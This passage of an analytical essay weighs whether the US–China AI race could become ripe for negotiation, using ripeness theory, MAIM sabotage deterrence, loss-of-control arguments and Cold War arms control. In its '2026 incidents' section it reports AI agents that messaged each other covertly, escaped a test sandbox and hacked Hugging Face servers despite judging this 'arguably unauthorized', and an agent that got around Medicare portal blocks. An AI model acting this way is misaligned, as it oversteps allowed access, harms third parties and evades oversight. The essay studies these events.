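Zartman also thinks productive negotiations need a valid spokesman on each side, a leader who represents the party and can make it keep an agreement. El Salvador's guerrillas belonged to five groups but negotiated as one alliance. The AI industry has no such spokesman. Amodei can commit Anthropic, but neither Zuckerberg nor Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, sees a need for a joint slowdown. Hassabis can praise a proposal in a post, but that does not bind Alphabet, Google's parent company. The July letter represented the views of more than a thousand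 employees, none of whom could commit their employers to anything.

A law would avoid this problem within the United States, though OpenAI has not said what role it wants the government to play or what should happen to a company that breaks the rules. Such a law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei accepts that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If that lead is six to nine months, and each wait of 60 to 90 days delayed progress by its full length, two to four waits would use up the lead, unless Chinese developers that copy American models slowed down too.

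The US government, which the companies want as an enforcer, is itself competing with China, and Bessent has ruled out a pause for that reason. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the same rivalry is a reason to pause. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead allows, and wants the United States to pause first to show China that it is serious, then negotiate.

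## Whether threatened sabotage makes the race unwinnable

Nobody could expect to win the AI race if each side could reliably stop the other from winning. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that great powers can do this through sabotage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The argument has four premises:

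1. Each state can see when a rival is nearing dominance.
2. It can disable the rival's project.
3. It will do so, despite the risk of retaliation.
4. The rival knows this and stops trying to win alone.

If all four hold for both sides, neither can escalate to victory, and neither has to fight and fail to find that out. The name MAIM echoes nuclear "mutual assured destruction", but a state practicing it disrupts a project that has not yet harmed anyone, rather than threatening to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare such disruption to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

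### Seeing a bid for dominance

Chips, data centers and computing power are the easiest signs of AI progress to watch. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they are unreliable, because a new algorithm or a better way of learning from data can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. A state could miss a breakthrough like this and lose the contest, or mistake a national cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack for no reason. Developers would also have a motive to understate their progress to avoid sabotage.

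A rival's time to react depends on the speed of the takeoff. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China may notice too late if the takeoff is too fast, and that the United States may never gain a decisive advantage if it is too slow. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would be enough time to act. But China would also have to judge what the research was leading to, and Delaney thinks predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than spying on it. He adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

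### Drawing a red line

Hendrycks and Khoja would treat an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy, as grounds for sabotage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this leaves very little margin for error. A developer could also approach that threshold in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand such steps, at different times in different fields.

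Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. This is a fair point, but everyone would notice a blackout, while AI research is automated gradually. By Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company has told investors that its business depends on getting AI to build better AI. So a leading company is openly heading toward the proposed red line, and no government appears to have publicly threatened to stop it.

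Inspections would make the line easier to enforce. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them, but MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it needs inspections to detect. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or large concentrations of computing power. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but the result would be closer to an enforced halt than to a deterrent against the final step.

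### Stopping a project or only delaying it

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI is vulnerable because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground. They add that most labs have lax security and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Mazarr replies that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Both claims could be true, since interrupting one project is easier than ending a national program.

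In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that a determined government could rebuild its data centers, move its training elsewhere or spread it across many sites. A trained model is also a file of numbers called weights, so destroying the data center that produced it would not destroy copies held elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney also think that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and a defender of MAIM replied under their article that theft arguably counts as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. Even so, China might lack the computing power to make full use of a stolen model, and theft would not prevent a loss of control.

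MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI development rather than stop it. In the tabletop exercises it describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other's projects, and both keep making progress, but more slowly. The sample is small, but the exercises suggest a long contest that either side might still win. A six-month delay would erase most or all of the United States' lead if China kept working, but the same delay on both sides would leave the gap unchanged.

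The worked example in the discussion of bargaining shows how reliable sabotage must be to deter a side from racing alone. There, racing while the rival halts is worth 95 and a mutual halt is worth 40. If sabotage stops the racer with probability q, and a race with no winner is worth 0 before costs, then racing alone is worth 100(1 − q) − 5, or 95 − 100q. This is less than the 40 from a mutual halt once q exceeds 55%. Sabotage that failed almost half the time could therefore persuade a side to keep to a mutual halt.

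The threshold is much higher if halting is unattractive. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, object that a state gives up about as much by halting its AI development as by losing its program to sabotage. If halting is also worth 0, sabotage has to succeed more than 95% of the time. It has to be about as reliable if halting is still worth 40 but winning is worth 1,000. This is the main weakness of threatening only to delay a rival, because a government that expects to gain enormously from winning will accept poor odds.

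Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. Sabotage aimed at the most dangerous methods would make safer ones more attractive and force the rival to spend heavily on protection.

But that protection could undermine the standoff. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore recommends that states avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. RAND's newer proposals would instead increase protection. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the American AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend parts of it. Governments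 have ordinary reasons to protect valuable infrastructure, so the vulnerability that MAIM requires will probably shrink unless they agree to preserve it.

### Whether retaliation deters the saboteur

States have sabotaged dangerous weapons programs before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that governments will take risks to keep a rival from getting a powerful weapon. They are weaker evidence of what China would risk against the United States, which could retaliate with a large nuclear arsenal.

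Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. They might also expect to keep up by copying American models, and so have no need to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defense against a bid for total power, and expect international norms to change as officials understand the stakes better. They recommend starting with limited measures that show a willingness to go further. They say sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it, because a developer fears losing its project whoever is responsible. This answers the objection about attribution but does little to remove the saboteur's fear of retaliation, since a government that lost a major project would probably suspect its main rival first.

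Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that every step holds. Delaney treats the steps as largely independent, though he notes that China would be less likely to act if it expected the United States to escalate. These are one analyst's judgments, but they show how an argument can probably fail even when each step seems likely to hold.

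### Whether either government believes it

In ripeness theory, a stalemate depends on what the rivals perceive, so the most important premise is that each government knows the other can and will stop its bid for dominance. If American leaders believed that China could sabotage any such bid, they would perceive an impasse even if they were wrong. They would perceive none if they thought their projects were safe, however capable Chinese saboteurs were.

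Mazarr finds that neither government seems to think in these terms. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts don't expect a sudden moment of strategic defeat. Trump's talk of winning fits this. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, said in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that China's government saw calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Neither reaction suggests that leaders expect sabotage to prevent anyone from winning.

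MAIM works only if leaders believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, because few governments would risk war to stop a rival from gaining a limited lead. But persuading leaders of this could be dangerous. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, finds that preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe this, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. The newsletter Import AI describes the result as a trap for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely.

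### From stalemate to sprint

The Lowy Institute's article argues that deterrence no longer works if the first-mover advantage is large enough. If the first country to build AGI gains a permanent monopoly on power, each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other can deploy one. Each government may understand that the technology could kill everyone and still consider certain defeat worse.

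This objection is strongest if a project can succeed before anyone can sabotage it. Rehman and colleagues similarly argue, and Mazarr repeats, that a state that reaches superintelligence before rivals strike can then prevent the strike. In that case, the threat of sabotage would give the leader another reason to hurry and hide its work. But rushing would gain nothing if rivals could reliably disable the project at every stage.

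A rival may also strike early. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it appears close to superintelligence, and so considers attacking first. Both would then be in the position of Fearon's gunslingers, with no third party to enforce peace between them.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that agreed warnings, gradual escalation and inspections would reduce those dangers. They may be right that MAIM is safer than a race with no rules, but each side could still hope to break out of the standoff, so their reply does not show that the race is a stalemate.

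### Whether the standoff would hurt

If the deterrent did work, neither side could win alone, but both could go on selling AI products, using them in their factories and improving them below the red line. Governments that mainly want economic growth might find this stalemate comfortable. Mazarr's alternative is designed to be comfortable. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, to stay roughly level in AI, and to protect themselves well enough that neither fears sudden domination. Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of progress. Either approach could reduce the risk of war and leave both governments with little reason to negotiate an end to the race.

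Hendrycks and Khoja still see deterrence as a path to cooperation. They hope it will hold for some years while states develop inspections that could eventually supplement spying and sabotage. They argue that wary governments would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. That ability would help enforce an agreement and address the obstacle identified in the worked example, but it does not explain why governments would want an agreement if the existing standoff were tolerable. Delaney offers a possible reason. If China feared superintelligence enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects in exchange for an American slowdown.

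A more painful standoff might also be less stable. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia. This would be painful, but a false alarm could start a war before either government had time to propose talks. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models.

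Iran provides a partial test of whether attacks on a program lead its owner to negotiate. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its program had not succeeded by November 2026. Iran cannot threaten the American nuclear program in return, so this was not the mutual standoff that MAIM describes. Still, the case is evidence against expecting sabotage alone to produce an agreement.

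Sabotage could nonetheless make an AI rival's serious bid for dominance fail while leaving both sides intact, an outcome the pessimistic argument considers unlikely. The offensive in San Salvador failed in much the same way. But the failure would change expectations only if the government that made the bid knew why it failed. Covert sabotage is the least likely to start a war, but its victim may blame a software fault and try again. An open attack would leave no doubt about the rival's ability to stop the project, but would be much more likely to start the war both sides wanted to avoid.

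## Whether fear of losing control can replace a stalemate

Reliable sabotage would make it impossible to win the AI race. Fear of losing control of AI could have a similar effect if it persuaded governments that victory wasn't worth having. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford University argue that anyone who believes the usual case for racing to superintelligence should already have reached that conclusion.

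### Why winning might not be worth it

The case for racing makes two assumptions: that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument and point to three dangers that follow from them:

- **War.** A nuclear-armed rival that saw its deterrent about to fail might attack first. The leader is safe from this only if the rival doesn't understand the stakes, can't see the project, or thinks it may win the race itself.
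- **Loss of control.** A system able to overpower the world's armies would threaten its own developer if it stopped obeying. It would also be harder to control, because a decisive lead requires AI to improve very fast, and control methods might not keep up.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier.

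The leader loses its lead if rivals can steal its research. Good security can prevent the theft, but it gives rivals more reason to attack. A winner would have to avoid all three dangers, so Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to do the same.

If Katzke and Futerman are right, people who most firmly expect a decisive result have the strongest reason to stop. Their argument is much weaker for a leader who expects only a lasting but limited lead. They acknowledge that in late 2024 most American politicians wanted a general technological advantage over China rather than a race to superintelligence.

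### Where a leader could disagree

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They show that the danger grows if superintelligence is decisive, but a president who trusted the engineers could accept that argument and still race. They also describe concentrated power as a danger to the country, but a leader who expected to hold that power might see it as an opportunity. Their model treats each state as a single actor, so it misses this difference between the leader's interests and the country's.

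They also give an example in which racing is the rational choice. The United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would not build superintelligence. The other dangers could reverse this result. If going ahead also carried a 15% chance of an equally disastrous war, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or about 24%, and the United States would do better to wait.

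Katzke and Futerman say that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, and the payoffs in their game support this. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, and mutual racing is worth 1. If their table is read to match their text, a side that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth an expected 10p and racing 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better once p exceeds 1/9, or about 11%.

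The required confidence is 90% in the example and 11% in the game mainly because victory is worth more, relative to mutual restraint, in the example. There, an American superintelligence that stays under control is as good as nobody having one. In the game, winning alone is worth 2 and mutual restraint is worth 10. If winning alone were worth 9, the required confidence would rise to 50%, and above 10 the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. So weak verification is enough only if leaders strongly prefer mutual restraint to winning alone.

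A developer racing alone might also face less danger than this argument suggests. Katzke and Futerman attribute part of the risk to competition, which pushes developers to neglect research on control. If one side stops as agreed, the other can take more time for that research, so cheating becomes safer.

### Whether inspectors could tell

Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail. They draw on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control is most likely to work when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology isn't deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. *The Manhattan Trap* claims that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centers that satellites could see, and because nobody can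 depend on superintelligence before it exists.

This was easier to believe in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic are now starting to use their most advanced models to train the next ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). They also sell advanced models, so an inspector would have to work out whether a large data center was serving customers or automating research, and might learn valuable secrets while doing so. A limit on all large training runs would be easier to check, but it would also stop companies from improving the products they sell. The newspaper reports that senior American officials doubt they could verify or enforce any agreement with China.

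Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than verification. They quote Allan Krass, who wrote that verifying nuclear arms control depends on a "mutually shared recognition of the futility and danger of the arms race".

### Futility and danger

A hurting stalemate depends mostly on each side believing that it cannot win, whereas a government could be confident of reaching superintelligence first and still fear losing control of it.

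Leaders may prefer a settlement to carrying on either because they believe they can't win or because they believe winning would be worthless, but they come to these beliefs differently. The two sides in El Salvador learned that they were deadlocked from a failed offensive, but a government that had to win to learn that victory was worthless would probably have no chance to negotiate afterward. Even when both sides fear superintelligence, each also fears that its rival will build it, whereas in a stalemate each side can see that the other is stuck.

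Zartman pictures a stalemate as a plateau that stretches on without relief, and a catastrophe as a precipice where things suddenly get worse. A catastrophe helps make a conflict ripe but isn't required. AI rivals who feared losing control but still expected to win would face a possible catastrophe but not a stalemate.

Fear of losing control fits more easily into Pruitt's version of the theory. According to Zartman, Pruitt adds to the reasons for negotiating mutual dependence, where each side needs the other to reach its goal. The United States and China depend on each other in this sense because neither can rule out an uncontrolled superintelligence by stopping alone. But when Zartman wrote in 2000, nobody had tested the idea beyond Pruitt's initial proposal.

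### South Africa, 1990 to 1994

South Africa is Zartman's main example of talks driven by expected harm. The white minority government and its opponents, led by the African National Congress, negotiated an end to apartheid without an outside mediator. Zartman says an impending catastrophe, rather than the number of people already dying, led the two sides to start and continue talks. The case shows that leaders can act on harm that hasn't happened yet, as leaders in the AI race would have to.

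Zartman says that both sides in South Africa perceived a stalemate, so fear did not replace one there. The expected catastrophe was the source of the pain, but both sides had also stopped expecting to win. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have stopped expecting to win in AI, so the South African case only partly supports the idea that fear could be enough without a stalemate.

The feared catastrophe can also be domestic. Zartman credits Stedman with the point that leaders may worry more about losing power to rivals at home than about the enemy. This could apply to China. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule, which gives Beijing a selfish reason to discuss the danger.

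South Africa may also be exceptional. Zartman finds that in major conflicts not settled early, the parties usually perceive a stalemate only once the conflict is highly intense. He knew of few if any studies of early settlements based on long-range calculations.

### The incidents of 2026

AI agents caused two incidents in the summer of 2026 that might count as the kind of recently avoided catastrophe that helps make a conflict ripe.

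In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, on computers that should have had no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on difficult tasks found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and looked for answers. They used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take over servers at Hugging Face. One agent's written reasoning called the attack "arguably unauthorized" before returning to the goal of finding a solution. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

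Agents had been leaving such messages since 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI began to uncover the break-in only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research firms, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the earlier warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

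On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine had also got around blocks on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

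Neither incident was a full loss of control, because OpenAI could still shut its agents down once it knew what they were doing. The damage was also limited. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor". OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". The Center for American Progress quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describing it as "by far the most visceral evidence we have so far" of what losing control might look like. Leaders can learn a good deal from such evidence, but they need some imagination to see it as a narrowly avoided catastrophe.

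### What leaders concluded

Fear had already helped revive American–Chinese diplomacy before either incident. In May, alarm in Washington and Beijing over Anthropic's Mythos led officials to explore an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At the Geneva talks in 2024, the Chinese delegation had dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap.

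Mythos alarmed officials largely because it could break into government databases and banks. A government that fears what a rival might do with such AI has a reason to want better AI of its own, whereas fear of losing control of AI is a reason to want everyone to slow down.

The fear of losing control of AI is easy to confuse with the fear of rivals using it. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a long warning about AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that he warned runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control, and an American official told the newspaper that this reflected private thinking in Xi's government. But *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, says Chen was mainly concerned with "hostile forces" using AI to spread rumors, gather intelligence and attack critical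 systems. *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea* ("China's spy chief fears AI could threaten the Party's power"; Dima, 2026) says he also named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as new threats. These more detailed accounts suggest that Chen was worried mostly about foreign use of AI, which gives China a reason to catch up.

There is better evidence that other Chinese officials fear losing control. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that China was watching the Hugging Face case very closely, and that the subject was coming up more often in official speeches, including one by Xi in July. Chan also said China seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind. A country in that position might favor a slowdown whatever it thought of the danger. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington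 think tank, calls it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would want a negotiated solution, especially while it believes it is at a disadvantage.

President Trump's reaction is the clearest evidence against the idea that the incidents changed leaders' expectations. In mid-September, less than two months after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, he called concerns about the dangers of AI a "hoax" and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" VOA reports that in Shenzhen in November he called the technology "almost completely good", although he added that "we have to watch it". His administration had become more cautious over the summer and begun to support a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced models, but it could do that without giving up the race.

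Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times before the September summit that having few if any guardrails on AI "likely suits both Trump and Xi just fine". If he was right, neither leader feared losing control of AI enough to find the situation very painful.

Many people who build AI are more worried. In the July letter, employees of leading AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI could develop faster than people could understand or control it, according to the Center for American Progress. In November, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, VOA reports. People who sign letters and publish warnings are not a representative sample of researchers, and neither statement gives a probability. The statements do show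 that the fear is common among experts, but those who would have to negotiate an agreement between the two countries seem to share it much less.

### When an accident hardens resistance

A worse accident might not change this, because Zartman finds that pain sometimes makes a party more determined to carry on. The most ordinary reason is that people try again after a setback. OpenAI did roughly this after the breach. It delayed some training, improved the isolation of its test systems and put more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning. This was sensible, but a company that treats an accident as a fault to fix can still expect to win after fixing it.

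Pressure can also make a party think worse of its opponent. When American researchers and executives warned about AI in September, China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Trump wrote that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centers, and that only China was happy about it. The Center for American Progress thinks Communist Party leaders probably worry more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model than about their own companies. Those leaders might therefore conclude from an American accident that the Americans need restraining, without seeing any need for limits on China.

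Zartman's hardest cases involve true believers, who take their suffering as proof that the struggle is justified. Similar reasoning in AI is that the more dangerous the technology is, the more important it is for the right people to build it first. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, told a forum in September, "You cannot do safety from second place", according to the Los Angeles Times. Anthropic also wants the industry to slow down together, so it doesn't treat the danger only as a reason to race. But a government that believed its rival was reckless could treat a serious accident as a reason to finish first.

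During the Iran hostage crisis, the United States expected pressure to make Iran negotiate. Zartman reports newer research suggesting that Iran saw the pressure as a sign that the Americans had not learned their lesson, which made talks impossible while the pressure lasted. He thinks an admission of error or pain by the other side can soften a true believer. The United States showed such contrition to North Korea in 1968, after North Korea seized the American spy ship *Pueblo*, though people usually cite that case as an aberration rather than a model.

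The pain in these cases came from an enemy, so giving in would have looked like surrender. If a country's own AI caused a disaster at home, its leaders would have no foreign enemy to defy and might find it easier to reconsider the race. If an American AI agent shut down Chinese hospitals, China's leaders would be much more likely to see it as an attack, whatever the US government said.

An honest account of accidents might make that kind of misunderstanding less likely. Toner thinks a good way to influence China is to show what American developers are observing and what they are doing about it. The Center for American Progress proposed that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face breach and let Chinese officials ask questions. Such a briefing would also let Beijing say its criticism of American companies had been justified. In Zartman's account,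 that kind of vindication can help a hardened opponent relax.

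## Whether nuclear rivals stopped expecting to win before they agreed limits

Premise 3 of the pessimistic argument is that nothing short of the outcome will change a rival's expectation of winning. The Cold War is a good test. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for four decades over weapons that each thought might be decisive, never fought the war that would have settled the question, and still signed limits. If their leaders stopped expecting to win before they signed, something other than defeat changed their minds, which counts against premise 3. If they still expected to win when they signed, the case counts against premise 1 instead.

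### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed international control of atomic energy. Under his plan, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages as control took hold, and no country could use its United Nations veto to escape punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto and to abolish atomic weapons before setting up any authority. It argued that talks could not be fair while the Americans could use their monopoly to coerce others, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

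Each side thought time favored it. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes a growing belief among prominent American officials that the United States could and should keep its atomic monopoly. In a memorandum written after mid-1947, the State Department assumed "a wide superiority in atomic weapons", probably for an indefinite period. Stalin had started a crash program in August 1945 to build a bomb, and he had no interest in a plan that might lock in the American advantage even briefly.

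Stalin's files, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, edited their counterproposals carefully. They added permanent international inspection in November 1946, after the Americans criticized its absence. The Wilson Center does not take this as a sign that they wanted an agreement. A reasonable-sounding alternative also helped Stalin deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Zartman excludes talks of this kind as insincere. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet proposal, concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his.

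The plan failed, as premise 1 would predict. In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. The test disproved, without a war, the American expectation of a lasting monopoly, so it should have given both sides a chance to reconsider.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

American officials responded to the Soviet atomic test by seeking a more powerful bomb. Twelve days after President Truman announced the test, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission urged his colleagues to make an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb, writing, "That is the way to stay ahead."

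The commission's scientific advisers disagreed. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but every member present opposed an all-out program. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They thought American atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviet Union built the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought this could work without inspectors, because nobody could be sure the weapon worked without testing it, and other countries would probably detect the test.

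The case for developing the hydrogen bomb prevailed because American officials feared the Soviet Union would build one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. Strauss, in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, called it unwise to renounce unilaterally any weapon an enemy could be expected to possess. On 31 January 1950, Truman met his three senior advisers for seven minutes and asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice.

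In a 1982 article in The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, examined Truman's decision to build the hydrogen bomb. He thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, building the weapon or renouncing it alone. But nobody showed Truman a third option, a mutual ban on thermonuclear tests along the lines Fermi and Rabi had suggested. Neither the American nor the Soviet government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have agreed to a ban, and the little evidence he had suggested that the Soviet program went ahead without hesitation.

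Truman, like Bessent, had a defensive reason to race. Believing that a Soviet monopoly on the hydrogen bomb might bring defeat was reason enough to build it, even if he did not expect to win with it. Only an offer to the Soviet Union could have shown whether the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma.

The fear was also exaggerated. The physicist Herbert York later compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet thermonuclear explosion and still caught up in time, protected by its much larger stock of atomic bombs. Bundy accepted the technical argument but thought waiting was politically impossible, because no president could have survived the appearance of a Soviet breakthrough. When the atomic monopoly ended, the hope of gaining an advantage and the fear that the other side would gain one had shifted to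 the next weapon.

### From the test moratorium to SALT I

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, without a treaty. In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced at a Kremlin meeting that his country would resume testing. Only the physicist Andrei Sakharov openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He argued that new tests would teach the Soviet Union little and would damage international security.

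Nearly three years without nuclear tests had not led the two sides to accept a stalemate. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could by striking first. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly put missiles in Cuba, partly to narrow the gap. He withdrew them after a two-week confrontation in exchange for an American promise not to invade the island and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

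The crisis had two of the features that Zartman looks for, a failed escalation and a narrowly avoided catastrophe. In August 1963 the three powers signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fear of a catastrophe was apparently enough to produce this agreement, even though the two sides had not both concluded that neither could gain an advantage. The United States was still far ahead, and the Soviet Union went on to build missiles rapidly. The treaty left the arms race largely intact, and both sides kept testing underground. A complete ban had failed partly because the Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

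The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in November 1969, fit the theory better. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that the Soviet military command accepted a deterrent role for nuclear forces by the late 1960s. In 1968, a Soviet Defense Ministry study found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. These are recollections, and the officials may remember their views as more cautious than they were. Still, the study came before the talks. It also counts directly against premise 3, since the ministry reached its conclusion by calculation, without first losing a war.

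In 1972 the two countries signed the SALT I agreements. One limited each side to two small missile defense sites, which left most of its cities open to retaliation. The other froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years.

In limiting defenses, both sides seemed to admit that neither could win, but they also gave up little. According to an essay published by the Virginia Military Institute, the defenses of the time could not cope with MIRVs, missiles carrying several warheads that could each be aimed at a different target, so mutual vulnerability became national strategy "by default". SALT I also placed no limit on MIRVs, which the United States had begun to deploy and the Soviet Union had not. Mutual vulnerability did come before the 1972 limits, but those limits covered defenses that no longer promised an advantage and left both sides much of what might still provide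 one.

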